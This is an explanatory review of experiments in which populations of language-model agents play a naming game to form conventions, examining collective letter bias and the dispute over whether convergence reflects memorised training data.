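# Language-agent convention experiments: group dynamics or memorised literature?

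## Conventions, naming games, Hanabi and the question of memorised text

In language-agent convention experiments, researchers have many copies of a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word) play a simple matching game with one another, to see whether the whole group settles on the same arbitrary choice. Groups of people do this in comparable games, and Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) reported in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* that groups of language models do it too. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the models had probably been trained on text about such games and might only be reproducing published results. Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they predict the same data, so the data can't be used to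 choose between them. Whether that is true here depends on what exactly a model could have learned from its training text and on how the games work.

### Conventions and emergence

Which side of the road a country drives on matters very little, so long as everyone drives on the same one. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory on cases like this in his 1969 book *Convention*, and his account is still arguably the standard one in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). Lewis starts from coordination problems, in which people gain by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) has two people who want to meet for dinner, at either Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they turn up at the same restaurant and 0 if they don't. For Lewis, a regularity R in how a group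 behaves in some recurring situation is a convention if the following hold, and if it is common knowledge in the group that they hold:

1. Everyone conforms to R.
2. Everyone expects the others to conform to R.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone wants general conformity to R, provided that all but one, at least, conform.
5. There is another regularity R′, incompatible with R, which everyone would want in the same way if all but one, at least, conformed to that instead.

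Clause 5 makes a convention arbitrary. Suppose one diner thinks the other will choose Luigi's with probability *p*. Going to Luigi's is then worth *p*, and going to Fabio's is worth 1 − *p*. With no information about the other person, *p* is ½ and the two restaurants are worth the same. Something other than the payoffs has to break the tie, such as what the other person did last time, or a leaning that both of them already had.

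In *The emergence of consensus*, Baronchelli (2018) distinguishes three ways a group can settle on an option. People may reason their way to it, they may share a psychological bias towards it, or the options may be equivalent and one wins by chance as people interact. Only the third way requires interaction, because people who share a strong enough bias, for example, would match without ever having met.

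Arbitrariness may also come in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this view to Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman and to Cailin O'Connor, who tie arbitrariness partly to how likely an outcome was to arise. On that view, a group that would settle on the same name 99 times in 100 has a convention only in a rather weak sense.

Experimenters usually define conventions less strictly than Lewis did. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues count as a convention any shared pattern of behaviour that everyone expects where two or more equivalent actions are available, without requiring common knowledge. They call a convention emergent when purely local interactions produce it across the whole population, with no central institution guiding the process. For consensus to be "spontaneous", Baronchelli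 also requires that the individuals not aim at group-wide agreement. That condition matters for the objection about memorised text. If agents pursued global agreement because they had read that such games end in it, their consensus would not be spontaneous in this sense, even with no authority in the set-up.

### The minimal naming game

*A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) sets out the standard model of how a convention can arise from nothing. In this game, *N* agents have one object to name. Each agent has a list of words, which starts empty. At every step, the simulation draws two agents at random, one as the speaker and the other as the hearer.

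- The speaker picks a word at random from its list and passes it to the hearer. If its list is empty, it invents a new word.
- If the hearer already has that word, the round is a success, and both agents delete everything else from their lists.
- If the hearer lacks the word, the round is a failure, and the hearer adds the word to its list.

Here is one possible run with four agents, A to D, and two made-up words.

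| Step | Speaker → hearer | Word | Result | A's list | B's list | C's list | D's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → B | tig (new) | failure | tig | tig | – | – |
| 2 | C → D | mop (new) | failure | tig | tig | mop | mop |
| 3 | B → C | tig | failure | tig | tig | mop, tig | mop |
| 4 | D → A | mop | failure | tig, mop | tig | mop, tig | mop |
| 5 | A → C | tig | success | tig | tig | tig | mop |
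| 6 | C → D | tig | failure | tig | tig | tig | mop, tig |
| 7 | B → D | tig | success | tig | tig | tig | tig |

Step 5 was decisive. Agent A had both words on its list and could just as well have picked "mop", which would have left three of the four agents with only "mop" on their lists. After step 7, every list contains only the same word, so no agent can ever produce a different one.

Large populations go through the same stages. Baronchelli describes simulations in which 2,000 agents quickly invent words at first, leaving about *N*/2 different ones in circulation. Failed rounds then spread these words for a long time, until the agents fairly abruptly settle on one. The number of pairwise rounds needed grows roughly as *N*^1.5, so the number of rounds per agent grows only as the square root of *N*.

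The version with just two names, which Baronchelli's 2018 primer covers, shows why the collapse comes. Write *n*₁ for the fraction of agents who hold only the first name and *n*₂ for the fraction who hold only the second. In a large, freely mixing population the gap between them changes as

d(*n*₁ − *n*₂)/d*t* ∝ (*n*₁ − *n*₂).

A lead therefore feeds on itself, and the bigger faction wins.

The agents in this model have read nothing, keep no score and have no notion of a group, yet they reach consensus every time. So convergence alone is weak evidence that anything sophisticated is happening inside a population's agents.

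### The experiments with people

In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) recruited people online to play a version of the game. Each pair of players saw a picture of a face and named it simultaneously, so neither was speaker or hearer. A match earned each player $0.50 and a mismatch cost each $0.25, though a balance could not fall below zero. They then saw both names and moved on to other partners. Players did not know how many others there were and were not paid for agreement across the group.

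Whether a group settled on a shared name depended on who could meet whom. In groups of 24 where anyone could meet anyone, over 60% of players were using the same name by round 12, and the whole group agreed on it between rounds 20 and 22. Groups of 48 and a single group of 96 also converged. When each player had only four fixed neighbours, local clusters formed and persisted. Success rates were still below 75% after 25 rounds, and on average only about a third of the group used the most popular name.

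Centola and Baronchelli also worried that some names are already popular, which would let players match without learning from each other. They ran a control in which everyone chose from a list of ten names, shuffled separately for each player, and found no distinguishable difference in the results. The same concern is more serious with language models.

In a second study, *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a settled convention can be overturned. They let groups agree on a name, then had confederates, people working for the experimenters, push a different one. There were ten groups of 20 participants, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, and the confederates' share varied between groups. The confederates acted as a committed minority,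 meaning they used the same name whatever the others did. Minorities that reached a critical size consistently switched the group to their name. Flint Ashery and colleagues put that threshold at 25% for the human experiment, compared with theoretical estimates of 10% to 40%.

The language-model study follows these designs closely. It uses a default population of 24 and a default list of ten names. As in the experiments with people, the reward for a match is twice the penalty for a mismatch.

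### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players that researchers use to study richer forms of coordination. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI systems. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, ranked 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one ascending stack per colour, for at most 25 points. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend one of eight shared tokens on a hint that identifies all the cards of one colour or rank in a teammate's hand. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero. Discards and completed stacks win tokens back, but Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards it needs. A hint therefore has to convey more than its literal content.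 "This card is red" can mean "play it now" if both players read it that way, while another team could use the same hint to mean "don't discard it". Experienced players settle such meanings beforehand, by playing many games together or using written guides, and a published guide lets strangers start with the same conventions.

A guide to Hanabi contains the game's conventions, so a model that had memorised one could start the game with a complete set. This is an important difference from the naming game, where no article would let a player predict which name the next group will choose.

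### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model has no memory of earlier requests unless the new prompt (the text the model receives) includes them. To make the model a player, a program writes a prompt containing the rules, the payoffs, the permitted names and a record of that player's recent rounds. The program extracts a name from each player's answer, compares the two names, adds the result to both records and draws the next pair. In the experiment by Flint Ashery and colleagues, the record covers the last *H* interactions, with *H* usually 5, and the *W* permitted names are single letters in shuffled order. A match is worth 100 points and a mismatch −50. Against a partner who picks uniformly at random among ten letters, every letter has the same expected value, 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35 points, so here too the payoffs favour no letter.

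All the agents in one of these populations run on the same model. What distinguishes them is their records, plus whatever randomness enters when the model answers. Temperature controls that randomness. A model gives every possible next word *i* a score *zᵢ*, and at temperature *T* the chance of producing that word is

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*).

As the temperature *T* approaches zero, the model almost always picks the top-scoring word, and as *T* rises, the odds even out. At zero temperature, two agents with identical prompts would give identical answers, so they would match on their first meeting without having formed a convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues kept the temperature constant and above zero.

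Self-play is play between copies of one agent, while cross-play pairs agents developed by different teams or produced by separate training runs. Coordinating with a cross-play partner without earlier contact or agreement is called zero-shot coordination. Performance can differ greatly between self-play and play with strangers. Bard and colleagues found that learning programs that did reasonably well at Hanabi with their usual partners were extremely brittle in improvised teams. Agents running on one language model are engaged in self-play, and some of their agreement may come from shared habits. What kind of group they form is also a little unclear. *Convention for One Thought* argues that a single person can have conventions, which coordinate past and future selves. Twenty-four copies of one model fall somewhere between that case and Lewis's.

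### Three things a model could have read

Data contamination, or data leakage, means that a model's training text already contained the material used to test it. With an ordinary exam, for example, the model may have seen the answers. Barrie and Törnberg extend the idea to simulations. They argue that the research literature on conventions is probably in the training text, so a model may recognise the game and reproduce what the literature reports. Their argument covers both how such games end and how players tend to move. These two kinds of knowledge differ from each other and from a preference for particular labels.

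A recalled outcome is agreement that a model produces because it has read that such games end in agreement. If agreement arises this way, a group should reach consensus and hold on to it whatever the agents' records contain, even with a committed minority pushing the other way. But something else must determine which letter the group agrees on, because knowing that everybody will eventually agree does not tell an agent which of ten letters to pick now.

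A recalled rule is advice for a single player, such as "repeat a name that worked, and switch to your partner's name after a mismatch". If the model took only such a rule from its reading, each agent's choices should depend on its own history in the same way for every label, while the group's outcome should depend on factors outside the rule, such as who meets whom. Consensus of this kind still counts as emergent under the definition in the reply by Flint Ashery and colleagues. Agents in the minimal naming game also follow a rule someone wrote for them, and their consensus is still regarded as genuine.

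An agent can prefer a label without knowing anything about games. Some letters may be likelier outputs than others, for reasons that could lie anywhere in the training text. If so, agents with no history should already favour one label, and separate populations should repeatedly converge on it. When Flint Ashery and colleagues offered the full alphabet, individual agents overwhelmingly chose "A" before they had any history, and the populations converged on "A". Even a much weaker preference can matter. In the two-name game the larger faction grows in proportion to its lead, so a slight imbalance in the opening choices can decide the result.

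## The population experiment that found shared conventions

Flint Ashery and colleagues built their populations from four language models: Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, all from Meta, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Unless they were varying a setting, they used 24 agents, ten letters and a five-interaction record. Populations of all four models reached consensus. They also settled on some letters far more often than others, in some cases even though single agents had shown no measurable preference at the start. This uneven choice of letters is better evidence of what the agents were doing than the consensus is, although most of the dispute is about the consensus.

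### What an agent is told

The prompt gives each agent a simplified and partly false description of its situation, in which Player 1 plays 100 rounds with one partner, Player 2. The program actually draws a new pair at random each time and records every partner's choice as Player 2's. The prompt doesn't mention a population or how partners meet. The only goal it gives each player is to maximise its own points, given how the other behaves. An agent that had read that such groups reach agreement would have to work out that it was in a group before it could try to bring that agreement about.

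The program asks the model which letter Player 1 should pick and uses the answer as the move, so the model acts more as an adviser than a player. Because the program reshuffles the letters each time, a habit of picking the first one listed would not favour any particular letter.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) give the remaining settings in the study's preprint, *The Dynamics of Social Conventions in LLM populations*. The temperature was 0.5, which squares the odds between any two letters compared with a temperature of 1. For example, odds of 3 to 2 at a temperature of 1 become 9 to 4 at 0.5. The program used top-K sampling with K = 10, meaning that it sampled only from the ten highest-scoring tokens (words or pieces of words). This helped to keep out answers that weren't on the list.

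Answers were limited to six tokens and had to start with the letter. The prompt does ask the model to think step by step and give a reason, but six tokens are barely enough for the letter and its formatting. The researchers put the answer first on purpose, since reasons written beforehand could carry a model's own biases into the decision. Any memorised knowledge of coordination games therefore had to affect the choice of letter directly, because no agent wrote it out before choosing.

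To check that the models understood the prompt, Ashery and colleagues replayed some agents' histories and asked about the rules, the order of events and the scores. Accuracy was nearly always above 80% and mostly close to 100%, though Llama 2 did worse at counting how often a player had used a given letter. In the preprint, they also report that agents often treated the partner as an opponent and sometimes accepted a loss to inflict one, although both players always receive the same payoff. A model smoothly replaying a textbook coordination game would not behave this way.

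### How the populations converged

The researchers measure time in population rounds. A round has as many pairwise interactions as there are agents, here 24, so each agent plays about twice per round. Matches are rare at first. Agents choosing at random among ten letters would match about one time in ten. Several letters stay almost equally popular for a while, and then one quickly takes over.

Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude settled on a shared letter by about round 15, which is 360 interactions, or roughly 30 per agent. By then, an agent's five-interaction record contains nothing from the opening phase, so an agent in a converged population sees only recent successes with one letter. Llama 2 took longer. It was the least advanced of the four models, and the researchers' use of a compressed version may also have slowed it. Populations also reached consensus with up to 200 agents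 and with a list of all 26 letters.

Flint Ashery and colleagues compared the rising success rate with that of the minimal naming game, averaged over 10,000 simulated runs with the same number of names, and found that the simple model matched it well. This match is only weak evidence about the mechanism, because in almost any process where a leading option tends to gain more ground, the success rate will start low, climb steeply and level off near 100%.

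### Which letter wins

In populations of each model, some of the ten letters won more often than others, whereas interchangeable letters would each win about equally often. The letters that won most often differed between models. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, and it raises the question of whether single agents already favoured the same letters before interacting.

To find out, the researchers asked for thousands of first choices from agents with empty records. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents showed a clear skew across the ten letters. Llama 2 and Claude agents did not (*P* = 0.100 and 0.410 in a chi-square test, which compares the observed counts with equal ones), yet their populations also appeared to favour some letters. The ten-letter evidence for these two models is weak, though, because it comes from just 20 runs with Llama 2 and 27 with Claude. With only two or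 three wins per letter on average, chance alone would make the distribution look uneven.

Runs with only two letters, Q and M, give a clearer test. The table compares the first choices of single agents with the results of 40 population runs per model. All counts come from Ashery and colleagues. The last column gives the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one if each run were a fair coin toss.

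| Model | First choices of M with an empty record | *P* for first choices | Runs ending on M | Exact two-sided *P* for runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2,435 of 5,000 (48.7%) | 0.068 | 40 of 40 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| Llama 3.1 | 5,079 of 10,000 (50.8%) | 0.116 | 40 of 40 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5,016 of 10,000 (50.2%) | 0.757 | 26 of 40 | 0.081 |
| Llama 2 | 5,010 of 10,000 (50.1%) | 0.849 | 36 of 40 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

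(The preprint prints 4,090 as Llama 2's count for Q. This must be a slip for 4,990, the only number that fits both the total of 10,000 and the reported *P* value.)

For Claude, the calculation in the last column is

*P* = 2 × Σₖ₌₂₆⁴⁰ C(40, *k*) / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.081,

where C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of 40. The sum is the probability of 26 or more wins for M, about 0.040. It has to be doubled because nobody had predicted which letter would come out ahead, so 26 wins for Q would have been equally striking. A fair coin gives a result at least this uneven about once in twelve tries. The same 26 wins would also be unsurprising if M's true winning rate were 70%, so Claude may well have a collective bias, but these runs don't establish one.

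The published article's claim of a collective bias for all four models with these two letters is therefore too strong, although the evidence is overwhelming for three of them. The evidence is also weak for one of the other pairs of names tested with Llama 3. X beat Y and Alice beat Bob in all 40 runs, but F beat J in only 24 (exact test, *P* ≈ 0.27). Ashery and colleagues nonetheless count this as a collective bias.

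The most telling case is Llama 3, whose agents chose M slightly less often than Q when they had no history. M still won every run, so an initial preference for M can't explain the result.

Llama 3.1's initial lean towards M was much too small for the population to have simply amplified it. After 24 first choices at 50.8%, M would be ahead by 0.4 of an agent on average, while chance alone typically puts one letter or the other ahead by about four. If the opening choices decided the outcome, M would have won only a little more than half of the runs.

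### Where the preference comes from

Flint Ashery and colleagues looked for the source by measuring how a Llama 3.1 agent chooses between Q and M after one interaction and after two. After one interaction, the agent's record can have four different contents. If the agent played Q and saw its partner play M, it chose M next with probability 0.951. (The published article prints 0.0951, but the preprint has the right figure, and the chance of Q in the same row is 0.049.) If it played M and saw Q, the probability of M was 0.005. After a match on Q it was 0.003, and after a match on M it was 0.990. The four cases are about equally likely, so the overall probability of M is

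(0.951 + 0.005 + 0.003 + 0.990) / 4 = 0.487.

This is not significantly different from one half (*P* = 0.110), and if anything it favours Q.

On average, an agent repeated its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. Both habits amount to playing whatever letter the partner had just played.

The rule "repeat what worked, otherwise follow your partner" can't produce a convention on its own. Suppose every agent followed it. When an agent about to play Q met one about to play M, each would copy the other and they would swap letters. When two agents about to play the same letter met, neither would change. So once everyone had played, the number of agents about to play M would stay fixed, and a population split 13 to 11 would remain split 13 to 11. The rule sounds like good advice for one player, and a model could easily have picked it up from its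 reading.

Consensus therefore depends on agents departing from the rule, which they begin to do after two interactions. The eight likely records at that stage form four pairs, and the two records in each pair are the same except that Q and M are swapped. If an agent treated the letters as mere labels, the two middle columns below would be identical.

| The agent's two interactions | Chance of M if the last partner played M | Chance of Q if the last partner played Q | Difference |
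|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch, mismatch | 0.848 | 0.451 | 0.397 |
| Mismatch, match | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| Match, mismatch | 0.936 | 0.841 | 0.095 |
| Match, match | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.010 |

All four differences favour M. They add up to 0.506, and spreading that over eight records gives the average probability of choosing M at the third interaction:

0.5 + 0.506 / 8 = 0.563.

Almost four-fifths of the excess comes from the first row. The agents in that row have failed twice. They played one letter, switched to their partner's, and then met someone playing the letter they had just given up. They follow this last partner 85% of the time when that means playing M, but only 45% of the time when it means playing Q.

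These numbers also show how the preference would spread. After two agents from the first row fail to match with each other, one plays M next with probability 0.848 and the other with probability 1 − 0.451 = 0.549, so the expected number playing M is 1.397. If each simply switched to the other's choice, exactly one would play M. For two agents from the third row, the expected number is 0.936 + 0.159 = 1.095. Each such mismatch therefore adds a little to M's share on average. As M spreads, more agents have successes with M in their records, and its lead grows.

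One interaction earlier, the balance leaned slightly the other way (0.951 + 0.005 = 0.956). Ashery and colleagues point out that anyone predicting the winner from the second interaction would have picked Q.

In their reply to the critics, Flint Ashery and colleagues describe collective bias as a population-level effect of interaction and accumulating memory in agents that tested as unbiased in isolation. This correctly explains how a preference grows into a 40–0 result, but the isolation test shows only that agents are unbiased when their record is empty. The asymmetry in the table is already present in how a single agent responds to a record. Interaction provides the records and compounds the effect.

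### What this implies about memorised text

A recalled rule would treat Q and M alike, and a recalled outcome favours neither letter, so neither explains the collective bias. Training text could still be responsible in a way unrelated to games. A language model's score for a letter depends on everything before it in the prompt, and some arrangements of Qs and Ms may make M more likely to come next.

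The bias also appeared without fine-tuning, the further training that companies usually use to turn a raw language model into an assistant that follows instructions. Ashery and colleagues repeated the measurements on a version of Llama 3.1 that had not been fine-tuned. They used two random strings as names, chosen so that the model had almost no initial preference between them (probabilities of 0.494 and 0.506). By the second interaction, the probability of the second string had risen to 0.630.

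In the same measurements, the raw model repeated the second string 68.9% of the time after a match on it, but repeated the first string only 46.6% of the time after a match on that one. The fine-tuned model almost always repeated a successful name. If this habit came directly from text about coordination games, the raw model should have shown it too, because the fine-tuned model started from the same training text. The comparison is rough because it involves only one pair of unusual names, and a raw model may treat instructions as text to continue. Still, it suggests that the habit depends at least partly on training to follow the prompt.

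The 2025 article is a little unclear about how individual and collective bias relate. In one passage, populations systematically amplify the preferences of single agents, but in another they favour letters that agents were less likely to choose at first. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that both happen. They used eleven pairs of words with social meaning, such as "her" and "his", and four models: GPT-4o, Phi-4, Qwen QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1. For each combination they simulated 1,000 runs with 24 agents, enough to detect much smaller preferences than 40 runs can.

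Some populations strengthened their agents' initial preference, some developed a preference where the agents had none, and some reversed it. For example, Llama 3.1 agents with no history preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of 24 tended to settle on "gay". With "her" and "his", agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preference, yet Qwen and Phi populations converged on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations converged on "his". The minimal naming game with biased agents can reproduce only the strengthening. Shared knowledge of how naming games turn out is unlikely to explain why different models converged on different words, although differences in their training text about the words themselves might.

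With two words and at most five remembered interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 different records (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024). The researchers obtained each model's probabilities of choosing each word for every record. Simulated agents then drew their choices from these probabilities, without calling the model again. The results agreed closely with runs that used the models directly. A population's behaviour therefore follows from how individual agents respond to their records and which agents happen to meet. The outcome is still hard to predict from an agent's first choice, because that choice reflects the model's response to only one of the 1,365 records.

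### The dispute over pruned word lists

Before turning to memorised text, Barrie and Törnberg objected to the 2025 experiment's simulation code. They argued that it contains the minimal naming game's deletion rule, citing line 75 of NG_module.py. Under this rule, a match clears every other word from both agents' lists. If the rule governed the language agents, the program would account for most of the result, because an agent that had matched on M would have no other word left to choose.

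In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues did not dispute that their agents used such a rule. They called it "an integral part of this paradigm" and said that they had implemented it accordingly. They wrote that they were interested in how pairs that have agreed on different names can still reach one global consensus. After a match, both agents meet others who may have settled on a different name, so keeping the matched name can hinder wider agreement.

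They also argued that pruning treats every name alike, so it can't explain why populations prefer particular ones. This second argument holds whatever is in the code. If agents have no preference between Q and M, a rule that treats the two identically should let each win about equally often, but M won 40 out of 40 runs in two of the models.

The objection's premise also looks wrong. The notes in *AI-norms*, the copy of the code repository that the critics cite, list NG_module.py and run_NG.py as the scripts that generate data for the theoretical minimal naming game, which involves no language model. They list a separate script, run_API.py, for running language agents through an online service.

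The published description of the language agents fits this division of labour. At every interaction, each agent sees the complete list of permitted names and its last five interactions, and the article does not mention any personal word list. The reported choices also fit. After a match on M, a Llama 3.1 agent still chose Q 1% of the time, which would have been impossible if the match had removed Q from its list. Some Llama 3.1 populations that began in complete agreement on Q also moved to M on their own, although pruning would have removed M from every agent's list.

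Even so, the notes establish only what the scripts are for. Only the code can show whether run_API.py also uses anything from NG_module.py. The researchers state that they implemented the update rule "accordingly", which is hard to reconcile with a program that never prunes. They may have meant the naming game in general, with the record of recent successes serving as a substitute for a shortened list, but they could have made this clear by stating which file runs the language agents.

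In the follow-up study, Flint and colleagues specify their procedure more clearly by giving an equation for how each agent's record is updated. After each interaction, the agent's own word and its partner's word are added to the record, and once the record is full, the oldest pair is dropped. A match doesn't delete anything else. Populations under this procedure nearly always converged, so language agents don't need pruned lists to reach consensus. But the procedure doesn't guarantee agreement. Large Llama 3.1 populations choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more" often remained divided, as did a few small Qwen populations choosing between "husband" and "wife".

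## Asking models whether they recognise the game

The critics' main objection, which Barrie and Törnberg made in May 2025, is that the models might have converged by drawing on research in their training data. This objection would stand even if nothing in the simulation code pushed agents towards agreement. Barrie and Törnberg also described the game to 14 models and asked what it reminded them of, and most recognised a coordination game. Flint Ashery and colleagues replied in August that a model can recognise a game without using that knowledge to play it. They are right, but they also infer more from the models' answers than those answers can support.

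### The argument for observational equivalence

The argument can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. The research literature on naming games and other coordination games is probably in the models' training text.
2. A model that receives the experiment's prompt can recognise the situation from that literature.
3. From the same literature, it can know how players tend to move in such games and how the games tend to end.
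4. Agents that drew on this knowledge would make the choices seen in the experiment, and their populations would converge.
5. Agents that lacked this knowledge and simply responded to their partners would produce the same data.
6. The observed convergence therefore can't show which kind of agent produced it.

Barrie and Törnberg conclude only that nobody has ruled out that the models are reciting, not that they have shown it. In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues restate the argument in a stronger form, that such games converge because the models expect them to. This version is easier to refute. To answer the original argument, they need to show that premise 4 is false or point to data that would differ between the two kinds of agent.

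Premise 3 combines a recalled rule with a recalled outcome, and the critics switch between the two. In one passage they suppose that a model knows how its local choices lead to a shared norm across the group, and in another only that it reproduces what players tend to do. Challenging premise 4 affects these two suppositions very differently.

The original researchers anticipated some of this. In a supplement to their article, which the critics quote, they argued that the payoffs treat all labels alike, so no strategy is best in advance, even for a player with information about the whole population. That leaves no winning letter to memorise, but a model could still have memorised a habit, such as repeating whatever worked last time, which doesn't favour any particular letter.

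### Fourteen models and three questions

Barrie and Törnberg tested whether models have the knowledge that premises 2 and 3 require. They kept the experiment's own description of the rules, payoffs and objective, but replaced the record of past rounds and the request for a move with three questions in a single message: whether the set-up resembled any existing model or theory in social science, whether the model knew the best move after a success, and how it thought the game would converge globally. They collected ten answers from each of 14 models, ranging from small ones such as Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B to Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

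GPT-4.1 then scored each of the 140 answers on whether the model had identified a coordination game, whether it had recommended repeating a successful choice, and whether it had predicted convergence to a unique global equilibrium (a state in which no player would gain by changing alone). It quoted a short passage to justify each score, and the researchers checked the scores by hand against these passages.

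Most of the models named a coordination game and gave the expected best move. They predicted global convergence less reliably, though many still did. In the example the critics print, GPT-4.1 described the set-up as a coordination game, compared it to the formation of social conventions and recommended repeating a successful choice. The critics acknowledge that it didn't mention the naming game. It placed the prompt in a very broad family of games, which also includes Lewis's two diners, but didn't identify the line of experiments whose results it was supposedly reproducing.

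Nor does a model need to have read anything about games to know the best move. Suppose an agent has just matched on a letter and thinks that its partner will repeat that letter with probability *q*. Repeating it is then worth

100*q* − 50(1 − *q*) = 150*q* − 50 points.

If the partner repeats the letter with probability *q* and otherwise chooses evenly among the remaining nine, switching to one of those nine is worth 150(1 − *q*)/9 − 50 points on average. Repeating is better whenever *q* is above 0.1, so the partner only has to be slightly more likely to repeat the letter than to pick it at random. A model could work this out from the payoffs in the prompt, so a correct answer doesn't show whether it recalled the result or reasoned it out.

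The convergence question has a different weakness, which is that it assumes the game converges and that there is something "global" for it to converge across, though the prompt mentions neither. Scoring the answers is also difficult because a game with ten interchangeable letters has ten equally good equilibria. A careful model might answer that play will settle on one of the ten but that nobody can tell which, and it is unclear whether this counts as predicting a "unique" equilibrium. The lower scores on this question could therefore reflect ignorance, caution or the wording of the scoring instructions.

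### One partner or a whole population

GPT-4.1 predicted global convergence, but its answer described only two players, who might fail to match at first but would both have a strong incentive to repeat a choice once it had worked. Flint Ashery and colleagues examined the critics' published data and found that most of the answers also used the word "both" or otherwise implied a pair.

They then repeated the test, but instead of asking about convergence, they asked whether the model was playing against a single player or a whole population. They asked eight models, including Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five times each. All 40 answers described a game between two players. Claude 3 Opus reasoned that a description of play against a population would probably have mentioned a different or random opponent each round. The most capable models added that if they were playing against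 a population, both the best strategy and the course of convergence would depend on how play developed.

These answers are some evidence against the recalled-outcome hypothesis. An agent that believes it has one partner has no reason to aim for agreement across a group. It may well know that populations in naming games reach consensus, but it would have to apply this to a situation it doesn't think it is in.

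Flint Ashery and colleagues also draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. They take the two-player reading as a strong sign that the models weren't relying on prior knowledge, because most naming-game papers, and much of the literature on coordination games, concern large populations. But the prompt describes only Player 1 and Player 2, so a model that knew the whole literature by heart would still answer "two players" if it read the prompt correctly. It could also be drawing on work about pairs who play the same game repeatedly, which GPT-4.1 brought up.

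Both tests also took place before any play, and an agent's view of the game could change as its record of play grows. In Centola and Baronchelli's experiment with people, several participants reported guessing that their partner had changed. A language agent has similar clues. If "Player 2" matches it on M and then plays Q in the next round, the agent has reason to doubt that it is playing with a single sensible partner. Nobody asked the agents how they interpreted such changes, and the reply suggests this as a topic for future work.

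### Why locking in would block consensus

GPT-4.1 also predicted that rational players would "lock in" to their first successful choice and keep it for the remaining rounds. This works with a single fixed partner, because the pair then scores 100 points every round, but it is a bad strategy when partners change. If agents A and B first match on M, C and D first match on Q, and all four lock in, then A and B will fail to match every time they meet C or D.

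The cost is easy to calculate for a population of 24 in which 16 agents have locked in to M and eight to Q. An agent in the smaller group has 23 possible partners, of whom seven play Q and 16 play M. Its expected score per interaction is

(7 × 100 − 16 × 50) / 23 ≈ −4.3 points.

If it alone moved to M, it could expect

(16 × 100 − 7 × 50) / 23 ≈ 54.3 points.

Staying with the first success is therefore not the best strategy for that agent, and it also keeps the group divided for good.

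This is the best argument in the reply, because it uses the critics' own evidence against premise 4. If agents had played as GPT-4.1 predicted, most populations would have stayed split into factions, reaching consensus only where every agent's first success happened to be on the same letter. Real agents switched letters much more readily. In the 2024 preprint's measurements, a single failure usually made a Llama 3.1 agent give up a letter that had just worked.

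The argument does not apply to a looser rule. An agent might have learned to repeat a success but reconsider after a failure, and such agents can reach consensus if they also depart from the rule in the right ways. Flint Ashery and colleagues don't regard this as a problem. They write that even if the agents knew from their training that repeating a successful name is sensible, the agents still had to adapt to whatever names they later encountered.

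The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The reply allows that a model may have learned a rule for individual play from its training text, which the critics would call data leakage. The group's agreement would still be emergent by the reply's definition.

### Recognising a game and using that knowledge

The recognition test would be stronger evidence about play if the models had answered under conditions closer to those of the game. In the test, a model could write several paragraphs analysing a description, whereas an agent in the experiment had six tokens for its answer, which had to start with the letter it chose. A model that can write an essay on coordination games may not use that knowledge when choosing between Q and M.

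Some of the models also differed. Barrie and Törnberg write that their results include the models from the original experiment, but their list contains neither Llama 2 nor Llama 3.1. It includes Llama 3 70B and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reply covers the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and adds Llama 3.1 70B, but it also leaves out Llama 2.

The wording also encourages models to claim recognition, because a model trained to be helpful will usually name something when asked whether a set-up resembles an existing theory. The critics didn't ask the same question about a set-up that no theory describes, so their results don't show how often models would claim to recognise one.

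Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that a model may recognise a game and still take the prompt literally, adding nothing from its training text, though they admit that this is difficult to test conclusively. They also cite research on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if they both cooperated. Language models played it neither like typical people nor like players who knew the game and simply cooperated throughout. That counts against simple copying, but a model could know the literature, use some of it and still play oddly.

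According to the reply, prior knowledge does get in the way in some games. Its example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In informal trials in early 2024, most models asked about their choices in this game said they had relied on the existing literature. People's behaviour in the ultimatum game departs from the textbook prediction in a well-known way, so models have a specific result to copy, whereas the naming game offers no such result for the choice of label. Still, the trials were unsystematic, and a model's account of its own choice isn't necessarily accurate in either game.

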